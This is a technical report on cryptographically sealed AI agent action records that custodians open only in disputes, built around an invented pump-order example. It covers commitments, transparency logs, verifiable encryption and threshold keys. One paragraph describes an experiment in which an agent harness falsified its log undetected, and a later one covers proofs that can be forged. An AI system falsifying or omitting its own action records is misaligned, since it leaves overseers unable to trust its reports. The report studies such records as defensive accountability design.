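# Sealed AI agent records that are opened only in disputes

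## What a sealed agent record is and who can open it

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that acts for a person or company by doing things like placing orders, moving money, editing files and exchanging messages with other agents. An action record is a structured entry stating what the agent did, when, for whom and with what result. To seal the record, someone encrypts its content and publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the content without revealing it. Any change to the record can then be detected, and only someone with the key can read it. In a dispute-only system, several custodians each hold a share of the key and use their shares only when an agreed release condition is met, such as a dispute between a buyer and a seller over an order.

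People who deal with agents want lasting logs that outsiders can check, but those logs also contain a lot that outsiders should not see. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026) describes an agent that sends an email for a customer. The recipient's address, subject line and body all end up in the audit ledger, where they stay for years because deleting an entry would break a tamper-evident ledger. *Soei* (2026) reports that in five months of one developer's agent logs, 1,326 raw records in 16 of 45 sessions contained strings that looked like credentials. Most of these strings were in the agents' own messages and tool-call arguments, because agents repeat secrets they have seen and pass them into commands.

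### One dispute over 1,024 records

This report uses one invented example throughout. A buyer's purchasing agent deals with a seller's sales agent for a month. The seller's system writes one record for each of the 1,024 calls it receives from the buyer's agent. The buyer then finds 400 pumps at its warehouse and says it ordered 40. Three records matter to the dispute: the quote (number 310), the order (number 311) and a later change of quantity (number 702), which the buyer says its agent never sent. Seven custodians hold the key that opens the records, and any four of them together can use it.

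Entry 702 goes through these steps:

1. The seller's system receives a call that changes the quantity from 40 to 400, and writes an action record of it.
2. The same system, which is the sealer here, computes a commitment to the record.
3. It encrypts the record to the custodians' joint public key.
4. It sends the commitment and the ciphertext to a transparency log, a public append-only list whose operator can prove that an entry is present and that nothing has gone missing. The log operator returns such a proof.
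5. Weeks later the buyer disputes the delivery and asks the custodians to open entries 310, 311 and 702. Each custodian checks the request against the release condition.
6. Four of them agree, and the three records become readable to whomever the condition names. Anyone who reads them can check them against the commitments published a month before.

The other 1,021 records stay shut.

The seller wrote entry 702 and knows what is in it. Sealing prevents everyone else from reading the entry and stops the seller from revising it once the pumps become a problem. If the seller were always willing to hand over its records, a commitment alone would be enough, because the buyer could check entry 702 against it. The encrypted copy and the custodians are needed when the party with the record refuses to hand it over, has lost it, or offers only the entries that help its side.

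### Commitments and salt

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns any input into a value of fixed length, here 32 bytes, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. Publishing the hash of entry 702 therefore commits the seller to the entry's content, but it does not hide that content. A competitor may know the record format and be able to guess everything except the quantity and the exact time within a given minute. With perhaps 10,000 possible quantities and 60,000 possible milliseconds, there are 600 million candidates, which one graphics card can hash in about a second.

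The cure is a salt, a fresh random value mixed into the hash. With a salt *s* and a record *m*, the sealer publishes

c = H(s ‖ m)

where ‖ means joining the two strings. If *s* is 32 random bytes, the competitor would have to guess those as well, which is hopeless. *ClaimReceipt* (2026), a format for evidence from agent evaluations, makes the same point about the price a customer is willing to pay, and it commits to such values with a keyed hash (HMAC) under a secret 32-byte value. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, does likewise for the arguments of tool calls. To reveal one call there, the sender hands over the salt and the arguments, and the recipient recomputes the commitment and compares.

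*AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes a record format in which the operator replaces each sensitive value with its SHA-256 hash before signing. The format has no field for a salt, so a reader could guess a removed amount or account number and check the guess against the hash. A sealed system has to encrypt the salt along with the record, or nobody will be able to check the record after the custodians open it.

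The same record must always produce the same bytes. Two programs can write the same JSON object with its keys in a different order, or the same number in a different notation, and the hashes will then differ even though nobody has tampered with the record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) avoids this with a deterministic binary encoding. If a sealing format doesn't specify the encoding, the losing side in a dispute can blame a hash mismatch on formatting.

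### The log and its two proofs

If a log operator published all 1,024 commitments as a plain list, anyone checking one entry would have to download the whole list. A Merkle tree reduces how much they need to download. The operator hashes each entry to get 1,024 leaves, hashes the leaves in pairs to get 512 values, and keeps hashing in pairs until a single value, the root, remains after ten rounds. The operator then signs the root together with the number of entries, and this signed statement is called a checkpoint.

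A proof of presence for entry 702 consists of the ten neighbouring hashes on the path from its leaf to the root, which take up 320 bytes. The buyer hashes the entry, combines the result with the first neighbouring hash, and hashes again. After repeating this for all ten, the buyer compares the final hash with the root in the checkpoint. A different quantity in entry 702 would produce a different root.

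A proof of extension shows that a later log contains everything an earlier one did, in the same order. Suppose the buyer kept a checkpoint from the middle of the month, when the log had 512 entries. In the tree of 1,024 entries, the old root is the root of the left half, so the operator only has to supply one more hash, the root of the right half. If the two together hash to the new root, the first 512 entries are unchanged. Other checkpoint sizes need more hashes, at most eleven for a log this big.

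Neither proof stops the log operator from keeping two trees and showing one to the buyer and the other to a court. To guard against this, logs use witnesses, which are outside parties that compare each checkpoint with the last one they saw and add their signatures. Witnesses help only if they are independent of the operator. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) describes a prototype with separate keys for the log and the witness, but both ran under one administration. The paper lists independence as something a real deployment must supply.

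Their verifier also never treats a message's presence in a log as proof that it arrived, and instead requires a receipt signed by the receiver. Similarly, in the pumps example, entry 702's presence in the log shows that the seller published it, but not that the buyer's agent sent the change. To show that, the record must include something only the buyer's side could have produced, such as the agent's signature on the request.

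### Encrypting each record under its own key

Public-key encryption lets the sealer encrypt to the custodians without first sharing a secret with them, but it is slow and handles only short inputs, so practical systems use hybrid encryption. The sealer generates a new symmetric key for each record, encrypts the record and its salt with that key, and then encrypts the key with the custodians' public key.

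A common variant derives the symmetric key instead of encrypting it. *Balancing Privacy and Compliance in DeFi* (2026) uses this variant for blockchain transactions that regulators may later have to inspect. Let *x* be the private key and pk = gˣ the public key, in a group where nobody can compute *x* from gˣ. For each record, the sealer picks a random *r*, publishes C₁ = gʳ, and encrypts the record with a symmetric key computed from pkʳ. Anyone who has *x* can compute C₁ˣ, which equals pkʳ, and derive the same symmetric key from it.

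Each record has its own key, so the key to entry 702 cannot open entry 703. This later lets custodians open only three entries.

Two other tools protect the private key. In threshold decryption, each of the seven custodians holds a share of the key and can use it to compute a decryption share. Any four decryption shares are enough to open a ciphertext, while three custodians together learn nothing. An enclave is an isolated area of a processor that runs fixed code on data the machine's owner should be unable to read. It can issue an attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which code is running.

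### Who wants what

The buyer operates the purchasing agent and wants proof in case someone accuses it, but doesn't want the seller's lawyers or its own rivals to read a month of its purchases. Racioppi (2026), in *Mandato*, calls ordinary application logs "nearly worthless in a dispute" because their owner can change them and nobody has signed them. The buyer may also have reasons to keep an awkward record sealed.

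The seller, as the counterparty, wants the same protections as the buyer, above all a way to get the record opened without relying on the buyer's goodwill. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026), a design study of records shared between agents and businesses, finds that each side must keep its own evidence because the message network underlying the design does not guarantee to retain anything. The study also distinguishes access to information from the authority to disclose it. An agent may be allowed to read a customer file but not to copy it into a record that others may later open.

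Sealed records may name third parties who never agreed to the arrangement, such as a warehouse worker, a customer or a patient. They gain nothing from most openings, but occasionally one of them is the injured party and needs a record opened. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests that such a person should see only the action that concerned them, its claimed basis, who is responsible and what remedy exists.

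Custodians are chosen because they have no stake in the pumps, but they still want little work, no liability, and no trouble with whoever pays them. They have to keep the records sealed until there is a dispute, and then be available to open them. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) describes a similar system, in which trustees guard lists of names until enough people have signed up. It requires that fewer than the threshold number of trustees collude beforehand, and that at least that number are still available when the time comes. The same is true of seven custodians with a threshold of four. Any four can collude to read everything, and if four disappear, the remaining three can't open anything.

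Courts and regulators become involved late and don't know the systems, so they want evidence they can check without trusting either side. The EU AI Act will give them more records to request, because it requires high-risk systems to allow automatic event logging. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the current starting dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) adds that operators must keep these logs for at least six months and supply them to authorities on a reasoned request, and that access to the logs should be audited. A sealed record that only a court can open would not by itself meet a regulator's request, unless its release condition allows for such requests.

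An outside attacker can read a public log and copy every ciphertext to decrypt later, if that becomes possible. The attacker can also try to steal four key shares or study whatever the sealer left unencrypted.

### Sello: encrypted receipts that only the owner can open

Sello, a protocol that Figuera (2026) presents with a reference implementation in *Notarized Agents*, is the most fully specified system of roughly this kind for agents. In Sello, the service that receives an agent's call writes the account of what the agent did, so that the only account doesn't come from the agent or the company running it.

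The agent's owner has an encryption key pair. When the owner obtains an authorisation token for the agent, the issuer includes the owner's public key in the token and signs the whole token, so a dishonest agent cannot substitute another key. The agent presents the token to a service, which checks the issuer's signature and carries out or refuses the request. The service then writes a short receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and SHA-256 hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt with the owner's public key, signs the encrypted package with its own key, and submits it to a public log. Independent witnesses co-sign the log's checkpoints. To reconstruct what happened, the owner hashes the token and retrieves every log entry carrying that hash. For each entry, the owner checks the proof that it is in the log, checks the service's signature, and decrypts the receipt.

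Receipts take little storage or computing time. A full receipt is 467 bytes whatever the size of the action, because it contains only hashes of the input and output. The receipts for all 1,024 calls in the pump case would fill less than half a megabyte. On an Apple M2 laptop, the median time was about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to verify one. Figuera measured these times with a mock log in the same process, so they leave out the time a real log takes to accept an entry. In a dispute, a decrypted receipt for entry 702 would give the hash of the request but not the figure 400. Somebody would still have to produce the request itself, and the hash would show whether it was the right one.

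Anyone can read part of each receipt: an identifier for the service's signing key, the hash of the token, and the address of the log. An observer can therefore see which service an agent used and group all receipts issued under one token. The format proposed by Emirdag, who warns that it reveals when and how often an agent acts, leaves a stable agent identifier, a timestamp and a sequence number readable. If the agent makes purchases, this information may be useful to a competitor even when every price is hidden.

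Only the owner can open a Sello receipt. If the owner loses the private key, every past receipt becomes permanently unreadable, and Figuera places key escrow outside the scope of the first version. If the buyer and seller had used Sello, the buyer would be the owner. It could open the receipt for entry 702, see that its agent did ask for 400 pumps, and then claim that the key was lost. The seller knows what it wrote in the receipt, but the protocol has no step that would let the seller prove to a court that the published ciphertext contains that request.

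With dispute-only opening, the seller can have a record opened against the buyer's will, and losing one key, or even three, no longer makes the records unreadable. But the owner loses the everyday view of its own agent, and providing that view is Sello's main purpose. A sealer could provide both everyday access and dispute opening by encrypting each receipt twice, once to the owner and once to the custodians. Figuera sketches a similar scheme with a regulator as the second recipient, but that regulator would hold a whole key and could read any receipt addressed to it at any time, even without a dispute.

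### What sealing cannot supply

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made a coding agent's harness (the software that drives the model and writes the log) falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out a reply from the model, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never produced. The log's hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before, verified in all 28 runs. A commitment would not have revealed the falsification either, because it protects a record only from changes made after the commitment.

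Omission is the harder problem, and Zhao proves why. Suppose a court asks whether the buyer had approved every order its agent placed. In one possible history, the agent placed only the orders on record, all of them approved. In another, it also placed an unapproved order that nobody recorded. The records, signatures and checkpoints are identical in both, so any rule that reads only those records must give the same answer, and "yes" would be wrong in the second history. A "no" is easier to establish, because one authentic order is enough if the record of approvals is complete and contains no approval for it. Opened entries are therefore better evidence that something happened than that nothing else did. If the buyer's agent withdrew its change of quantity an hour later and the seller's system never recorded the withdrawal, opening entry 702 will make the seller's case look stronger than it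 is.

A second account kept by someone else helps reveal alterations. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of the traffic between harness and model, and comparing the two accounts exposed 64 of 66 alterations with no false alarms on 84 clean records. Sello's receipts also provide a second account, but they cover only actions that touch a participating service. Figuera suggests having designated services emit a signal every few seconds so that a missing signal would be suspicious, but concedes that the operator could drop those signals too.

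A log can also hold a receipt and fail to return it. A proof of presence covers only the entry it comes with, so a log operator that returns ten of twenty receipts passes every check on those ten. This can happen without malice, because Rekor, the public log Sello uses as its reference, does not index the field owners use to look up their receipts. Figuera lists three remedies. The log can sign a statement that its answer is complete, the owner can download and scan the whole log, or services can submit each receipt to several logs. Emirdag requires consecutive numbering, which is easy to add. A court that receives entries 701 and 703 knows to ask for 702, but numbering can't reveal a call that was never numbered.

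Records can also be false from the start because the people who could have contradicted them agreed not to. Sello assumes that at least one service the agent called is honest. Emirdag states that an operator and a log's custodian who collude can invent, suppress or change evidence without being detected by anyone who relies on that log alone. A buyer and seller are unlikely to collude while they are fighting over 360 pumps, but much more likely to when the records will be read by a tax office or an insurer.

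### What is in use for agents in late 2026

Very little of this is in use. Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three had an append-only log written by the runtime itself. According to Figuera, no services issue Sello receipts in 2026, and they have no reason to start unless the law or a payment system requires receipts.

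Systems for signed but unsealed evidence are more developed than those for sealed records. Google's Agent Payments Protocol has users sign mandates and merchants sign the checkout they offer, and its specification describes how the parties bring these together in a dispute. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how ready merchants' websites are for shopping agents, notes that such mechanisms work only where a merchant has adopted them, and that a signed cart does not show that it matched what the person asked for.

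Formats for agent records are still proposals. *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, refers to at least seven rival drafts. Several of them build on SCITT, a general architecture for transparency logs. Another IETF draft already cites SCITT as a numbered standards document, RFC 9943. Bindschaedler and colleagues have a prototype of about 1,500 lines that encrypts each record under its own key and posts only Merkle roots to a public blockchain, at a measured cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. Only the operator holds the master secret, so disclosure depends on the operator's cooperation. Racioppi's Mandato is still under construction.

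One commercial product encrypts agent records that its users can't decrypt, though for a purpose other than settling disputes. According to *The Multi-Agent Auditability Gap* (2026), a practitioner's blog post, OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI has since June 2026 encrypted the messages its main agent sends to sub-agents, and only OpenAI's servers can decrypt them. The developer's log shows that the main agent delegated a task, but not what the message said. The design of *Accord* (2026), an arbitration system for the Solana blockchain, also relies on a single key holder. The person filing a dispute encrypts the evidence for one operator, who reads it and re-encrypts it for the jurors. The jurors can check the evidence against a published hash, but the operator could leak it or withhold it from some of them.

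The closest design to the seven custodians is in *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026), which describes a platform for AI outputs that anyone can challenge. The operator encrypts each request and response and publishes them with a signed receipt containing their hashes. If someone files a formal challenge within a fixed period, a committee of verifiers starts enclaves. The holders of key shares release them to enclaves that attest that they are running the right code. Each enclave then decrypts the request, runs the model again and compares the outputs byte for byte. This shows whether the operator ran the stated model on the stated input, but it would not show who asked for 400 pumps. The enclaves also reassemble the application's entire private key to decrypt one request, whereas the buyer and seller need to open three records and keep 1,021 sealed. As of December 2026, no service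 in operation appears to do this for agents' action records.

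## Proving that the ciphertext contains the committed record

When the seller's system seals entry 702, it publishes a commitment and a ciphertext, but nothing so far forces the two to match. The system could commit to the true record and publish random bytes in place of the ciphertext, or encrypt the true record to its own key instead of the custodians' key. The log operator would accept either entry, because a valid ciphertext also looks like random bytes. Four custodians discover the problem weeks later, when they compute their decryption shares and get meaningless bytes, and by then the seller may have sealed the whole month's records that way.

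An earlier escrow system, the Clipper chip of 1993, failed like this. It added a field to each encrypted call that let US investigators recover the key, and the receiving chip checked that field against a 16-bit checksum. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls finding that about 65,000 tries produced a field that passed the check but was useless for decryption.

### What the proof has to guarantee

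Verifiable encryption is encryption with a proof that the ciphertext contains a value satisfying a public statement. For entry 702, the proof would show that the ciphertext contains a salt *s* and a record *m* with H(s ‖ m) = c.

*Verifiable Encryption from MPC-in-the-Head* (Takahashi and Zaverucha, 2024) uses a definition in which a key generator produces the public and private keys. A prover, here the seller, runs a protocol with a verifier, who can be the buyer, the log operator or anyone else who knows the public key and the statement. If the verifier accepts, a compression step reduces the transcript to the ciphertext that needs to be kept. A receiver, here the custodians, later recovers the plaintext with the private key.

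Such a scheme must work when everyone is honest. It must also be sound, meaning that if the verifier accepts, the receiver will recover a value that satisfies the statement, except with negligible probability, even if the prover cheats. Finally, it must keep the record secret from the verifier. Someone who doesn't know the record could produce a transcript that no feasible computation can distinguish from a real one, so the verifier learns nothing about the record from the transcript. This secrecy can't be absolute, because a verifier with unlimited computing power could try every private key.

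Most practical schemes prove a statement about a single number rather than a document. The seller picks a random number *k* for each record, derives the record's symmetric key from it, and publishes d = gᵏ. The seller then proves that the custodians' ciphertext contains the same *k* used to compute *d*. This proof shows that the custodians can obtain *k*, but not that *k* unlocks the right record.

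### Fair exchange and the absent third party

Escrow that is opened only when a deal goes wrong originated in research on online trading. *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures* (Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, 1998) addresses how two strangers can swap signed items, such as an electronic check for an airline ticket, without either being able to keep both. An "optimistic" protocol involves a trusted third party only if someone cheats or a system crashes, rather than in every trade.

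1. The customer and the airline each send a public value that pins down the signature they promise without giving it away.
2. The customer encrypts the missing piece of its signature to the third party and proves to the airline that the ciphertext contains it.
3. The airline does the same for the customer.
4. The customer sends its missing piece in the clear, and then the airline sends its own.

If the airline takes the check and stops responding, the customer brings the airline's ciphertext to the third party, who decrypts it. If the customer stops responding after step 3, the airline can ask for the same help, but it must first deposit its own piece for the customer to collect. If step 3 never happens, the customer can have the third party cancel the exchange and refuse to decrypt for either side. These procedures don't need a deadline, so neither side has to choose between waiting too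 long and giving up too early.

Each ciphertext also carries a label, which is public text bound to it at encryption. The third party decrypts only when a request fits the label. In the pumps case, the label could identify the release condition, so that nobody could later submit entry 702 for decryption under a looser condition.

The proofs in steps 2 and 3 allow the third party to stay out of the exchange unless there is a dispute. Without them, the customer would hand over a check in exchange for a ciphertext that might contain nothing. Asokan and colleagues point out that some earlier protocols gave the cheated party only an affidavit of what it was owed, while theirs delivers the signature itself.

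### Cut and choose

Their proof uses an old trick: prepare many copies, let the other side inspect some of them at random, and use the rest. Applied to entry 702, the seller and a verifier run this round N times:

1. The seller derives a random mask *u* from a fresh seed, together with the randomness for encrypting it, and encrypts *u* to the custodians. It sends the verifier a hash of this ciphertext and gᵘ.
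2. The verifier flips a coin.
3. On heads, the seller reveals the seed. The verifier rebuilds the mask, the ciphertext and the hash, and so knows that this ciphertext was honest.
4. On tails, the seller sends the ciphertext and the sum v = u + k. The verifier divides gᵛ by *d*, which should give gᵘ, and checks the hash.

The verifier keeps the ciphertexts and sums from the tails rounds. To open the record, the custodians decrypt *u* from one of these ciphertexts and subtract it from the matching sum *v* to get k = v − u. Neither answer reveals *k*, because the verifier learns only *u* on heads and only *v* on tails.

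A seller who wants the custodians to get noise has to put garbage in every tails round, since one honest ciphertext there is enough to recover *k*. But garbage in a heads round fails the inspection, so the seller has to guess all N coins in advance. The probability of success is 2⁻ᴺ, or about one in 1.1 trillion for N = 40. Asokan and colleagues considered 40 rounds enough for most uses and put the traffic at about 4 KB.

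That figure assumes a live verifier. The proof in a log entry must be checkable later, so the seller computes the coin flips itself by hashing its own first messages. A dishonest seller can then retry in private until the flips let a false proof pass. At 600 million hashes a second, one graphics card could forge a 40-round proof in about half an hour. With 80 rounds, which the paper recommends for this case, the same card would need tens of millions of years. Designers now usually aim for a 2⁻¹²⁸ chance of success per attempt.

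### One long challenge in place of many coins

*Practical Verifiable Encryption and Decryption of Discrete Logarithms* (Camenisch and Shoup, 2003) removes the repetition by using a form of encryption, due to Paillier, that puts the plaintext in an exponent. In simplified form, the ciphertext of *k* is e = yʳhᵏ modulo n², where *y* comes from the custodians' public key, *r* is random, and the key holder can easily recover the exponent of *h*. The seller must show that the exponent of *h* in *e* equals the exponent of *g* in *d*.

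The seller picks two random masks *a* and *b* and sends yᵃhᵇ and gᵇ. The verifier replies with a long random number *z*. The seller returns A = a + zr and B = b + zk, and the verifier checks that yᴬhᴮ equals yᵃhᵇ·eᶻ and that gᴮ equals gᵇ·dᶻ. The same B has to satisfy both equations. A seller who used different values of *k* in *e* and *d* couldn't expect to answer more than one value of *z*, so a single round is enough. The seller must also prove that *k* lies in a certain range, because the two groups have different sizes and a large *k* would wrap around differently in each.

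The verifier can check this proof, discard it and keep a short ciphertext, whereas with cut and choose the verifier must keep much of the transcript. The scheme also works with threshold decryption, so seven custodians could share the key.

Custodians decrypt ciphertexts for strangers, which makes another attack possible. A competitor could copy the ciphertext of entry 703, alter it slightly, publish the result as its own entry and stage a dispute to have it opened. If the encryption allows such alterations, the decrypted text may reveal the original record. Camenisch and Shoup prove their scheme secure against this attack and report that several earlier verifiable encryption schemes had overlooked it.

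This scheme requires arithmetic modulo n², which takes more computation now that safe key sizes have grown from 1,024 bits to 3,072 or more. Takahashi and Zaverucha estimate that their own scheme for discrete logarithms has faster proving and checking and smaller ciphertexts.

### Sharing a key so that anyone can check the shares

All of this assumes that the seven custodians already have a joint public key. Publicly verifiable secret sharing, which Camenisch and Shoup credit to Stadler in 1996, doesn't need one. The seller picks a polynomial *f* of degree three with f(0) = k, so that any four points on it determine *k*. The seller encrypts each share f(i) to custodian *i*'s own public key and publishes *g* raised to each of the polynomial's four coefficients. Anyone can compute g to the power f(i) from those four values, and a verifiable encryption proof then shows that custodian *i*'s ciphertext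 contains that exponent. If all seven proofs are valid, any four custodians can recover *k*.

The seller can choose different custodians for each record this way, and the custodians never have to meet to create a key. But each record needs seven ciphertexts and seven proofs. *Verifiable Encryption and Applications to Group Signatures and Signature Sharing* (Camenisch and Damgård, 1998) generalised the cut-and-choose scheme and extended it to threshold encryption.

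### Imaginary parties

Takahashi and Zaverucha wanted a method that works with almost any public-key encryption scheme and many kinds of statement. They started from multiparty computation (MPC), in which several parties together compute a result from secret inputs without revealing those inputs to one another. In "MPC in the head", the prover simulates all the parties itself and lets the verifier inspect most of them.

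The seller splits *k* into 85 random shares that add up to it, one for each of 85 imaginary parties, and encrypts each share to the custodians. It also publishes *g* raised to each share. The verifier picks one share to stay closed, and the seller opens the other 84 by revealing each share and the randomness used to encrypt it. The verifier re-encrypts those shares, compares the results with the ciphertexts, and checks that the product of the published values is *d*. Later, the custodians recover *k* by decrypting the closed share and adding it to the 84 public ones. To make this recovery fail, the seller has to corrupt the share that stays closed, and it has a 1 in 85 chance of guessing which one that will be. Twenty repetitions reduce the chance to 85⁻²⁰, about 2⁻¹²⁸.

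The number of parties is adjustable. With four parties and 64 repetitions, the proof is twice as large but takes about a seventh of the time. The Rust library *verifiable_encryption 0.2.0*, published on docs.rs, implements the scheme.

Takahashi and Zaverucha also found a flaw in the older Camenisch–Damgård construction. Some encryption schemes, including many built on lattices, rarely decrypt a correct ciphertext to the wrong value. An honest user will practically never see this, but a malicious sealer can search for randomness that causes it and build a ciphertext that passes every check but decrypts to the wrong value. The fix is to compute the randomness by hashing the message, so that the sealer can't choose it freely.

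### A proof about the key leaves out the record

The custodians now reliably receive *k*, but the record sits in a separate symmetric ciphertext. A seller who escrows *k* honestly can still encrypt garbage in place of the record. Asokan and colleagues faced the same gap when they turned from signatures to data such as stock quotes, and they repeated an earlier suggestion that an independent authority certify the data's quality.

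A second weakness is that AES-GCM, among the most widely used ciphers, and its main rival, ChaCha20-Poly1305, don't commit to their key, as Grubbs explains in *Hunting Invisible Salamanders* (2020). AES-GCM attaches a tag that lets the key holder detect tampering, but more than one key can fit the same ciphertext and tag. Someone who chooses two keys can build one ciphertext that decrypts without error to one message under the first key and to another under the second.

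Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues used this in *Fast Message Franking* (2019) to break Facebook Messenger's system for reporting abusive attachments. A sender could send an abusive image that the recipient couldn't report. Lutra Security's *Salamander/MIME* applies the idea to encrypted email, so that a single message reads differently to each recipient.

Suppose the seller encrypts each record once and wraps the symmetric key twice, once for the buyer's everyday use and once for the custodians. With AES-GCM, the seller could wrap two different keys and craft a ciphertext that decrypts to an order for 40 pumps for the buyer and 400 for the custodians. The published commitment can match only one of these orders, so whoever receives the other can detect the mismatch by recomputing the hash after decrypting. A buyer whose software skips that check could accept the wrong record.

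A key-committing cipher prevents this, for example by adding a hash of the key to the ciphertext. Dodis and colleagues go further with what they call encryptment, a single operation that encrypts a message and commits to it. Recent software has still had key-commitment flaws. In December 2025, AWS's *Key Commitment Issues in S3 Encryption Clients* disclosed that its storage encryption libraries for six programming languages lacked key commitment, so in one configuration an attacker could replace the encrypted data key. In April 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-6550* reported a flaw in its Python encryption library that let a local attacker bypass the key-commitment rule through a shared cache.

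Key commitment also gives the proof a published value to check the key against. Takahashi and Zaverucha can prove that the escrowed AES key encrypts a known 16-byte block to a published output. Several keys may produce the same output for one block, so they advise using two blocks, which can add up to twice the overhead. The custodians then hold the only key that matches the published outputs, but the ciphertext could still decrypt to garbage.

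### Covering the record as well

A general zero-knowledge proof system can prove any statement that a program can check. The seller would prove that it knows a salt, a record and encryption randomness such that the salt and record hash to *c*, and that encrypting them with that randomness under the custodians' key gives the published ciphertext. For a hybrid scheme, the program would also run the symmetric cipher. This would fully prove that the ciphertext contains the committed record, but it is inefficient because neither SHA-256 nor public-key encryption suits these proof systems. Takahashi and Zaverucha estimate that proving the public-key encryption alone in Spartan, a system that needs no trusted setup, takes at least two million constraints, the elementary equations into which such a system breaks a program. They estimate that proofs for SHA-256 in another system, Limbo, are 100 to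 200 KB.

They measured the specialised schemes at 128-bit security on a 3.6 GHz Intel Xeon:

| Scheme | Encrypted value | Proof size | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camenisch and Damgård, cut and choose | number *k* | 14.8 KB | 8 ms | 5 ms |
| Takahashi and Zaverucha, 85 parties | number *k* | 4.3 KB | 101 ms | 101 ms |
| Takahashi and Zaverucha, 4 parties | number *k* | 8.4 KB | 15 ms | 12 ms |
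| Takahashi and Zaverucha, post-quantum | AES key, one block | 21.9 KB | 67 ms | 66 ms |
| Spartan (estimate) | number *k* | over 100 KB | tens of seconds | not given |

For the month's 1,024 records, the 85-party proofs would add 4.4 MB and under two minutes of computing. With seven separate shares per record, they would add about 31 MB and twelve minutes. That is manageable, though even the smallest proof in the table is nine times the size of a whole Sello receipt. Using Spartan would take hours and more than 100 MB. Newer proofs, including those of Bernard, Elkazdadi and colleagues (2026) for lattice ciphertexts, are narrowing part of the gap.

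The seller can also avoid the symmetric cipher by cutting the record into pieces of about 31 bytes and committing to them as exponents instead of hashing the record: C = g₁^m₁ · g₂^m₂ ⋯ hˢ, where the salt *s* is the last exponent. Camenisch and Shoup's proof extends to such products, so the seller can prove that the ciphertext contains the record itself. The work grows in proportion to the number of pieces, and a receipt of Sello's size has sixteen. This method suits short records but would be impractical for a long transcript.

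For large files, *Plaintext-Scale Fair Data Exchange* (2025) treats the data as values of a committed polynomial and proves that the ciphertexts encrypt those values under a committed key. It checks only a pseudorandom subset of the ciphertexts and relies on error correction to repair any errors in the rest. If a cheater had to corrupt half the blocks to make a file unreadable, 128 random checks would all miss the damage with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. A single short record has too few blocks for this. Sealing the whole month's records as one file would provide enough blocks, but they would all share one key, so the custodians could no longer open just three entries.

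### Checking at opening instead

The alternative is to skip the proof, which saves computation. When the custodians open entry 702, anyone who sees the result can hash it and compare the hash with *c*. If they differ, the arbitrator rules against the seller, who signed both the commitment and the ciphertext. The seller may reply that the custodians decrypted the entry wrongly, so the custodians need to prove that they decrypted it correctly. Camenisch and Shoup's scheme includes such a proof, which is needed only for entries that somebody opens.

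This is probably enough for the pump dispute. The seller wants to be paid for 400 pumps, and if entry 702 turns out to be noise, the seller loses its evidence for 360 of them. It has no reason to risk that to save a tenth of a second of computing. The same is true of most commercial disputes between identifiable, solvent companies over a known sum.

But the penalty has to be larger than what the seller could gain by hiding something. A seller whose records would expose a ten-million-dollar fraud would rather lose a dispute over pumps than reveal them. The seller could also fill every ciphertext with garbage and keep the real records and salts in its own files. In a dispute, it could then blame a software fault, hand over only the entries that help it, which would match their commitments, and claim that the others were lost. The custodians were meant to prevent this selective disclosure, so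 the rule has to penalise an unreadable ciphertext even when the seller later produces a matching record.

A ruling against a seller doesn't help if the seller has gone bankrupt or disappeared, and a deposit would cover the loss only up to the amount deposited. Some people also need the record's content rather than a ruling. A warehouse worker hurt by a machine that an agent was controlling wants to know which command the agent sent, and a regulator tracing a fault across fifty companies gains little from a finding that one of them sealed random data instead of its record. Without the proof, they would have only the kind of affidavit that Asokan and colleagues set out to improve on. Where such people may depend on the records, the proof is worth the few kilobytes it adds, and the log operator should refuse entries without one.

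If the buyer is allowed to see the record, the seller can give the buyer's agent the record, the salt, the symmetric key and the encryption randomness at the time of the call. The agent then repeats the encryption and checks that the result matches the ciphertext byte for byte. This covers both the record and the key and needs no zero-knowledge proof, but it doesn't help third parties if the buyer and seller collude to hide something. Spot checks by an outsider are weaker. Inspecting 40 of the 1,024 entries exposes those 40, and if only one entry is spoiled, the chance of finding it is about 4%.

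Even the most complete of these proofs shows only that the ciphertext contains the committed record, not that the record is accurate. If the buyer's agent had asked for 40 pumps and the seller's system had recorded 400, the commitment and the ciphertext would both be made from the record of 400, and the proof would still verify.

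## Splitting the opening key with threshold decryption

Most of the proofs above assume that the seven custodians have a joint public key, and that any four of them can use the matching private key. It is easy to split a private key into pieces but hard to use it without putting it back together. Any computer that reassembled the key to open entry 702 could then open the whole month's records. Threshold decryption lets the custodians use the key without reassembling it, whereas the EigenAI design described earlier reassembles its key inside enclaves.

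### Shamir sharing

Adi Shamir's 1979 method hides a secret in a polynomial. If opening a record takes any two of three custodians, for example, the polynomial can be a straight line, because it takes two points to determine a line.

The arithmetic uses powers of 2 modulo 23, which repeat after eleven values, so exponents can be reduced modulo 11. Let the private key be 5. Someone picks a random slope, here 4, and computes points on the line f(z) = 5 + 4z modulo 11. Custodian 1 gets f(1) = 9, custodian 2 gets f(2) = 13 ≡ 2, and custodian 3 gets f(3) = 17 ≡ 6. The public key is 2⁵ = 32, which is 9 modulo 23.

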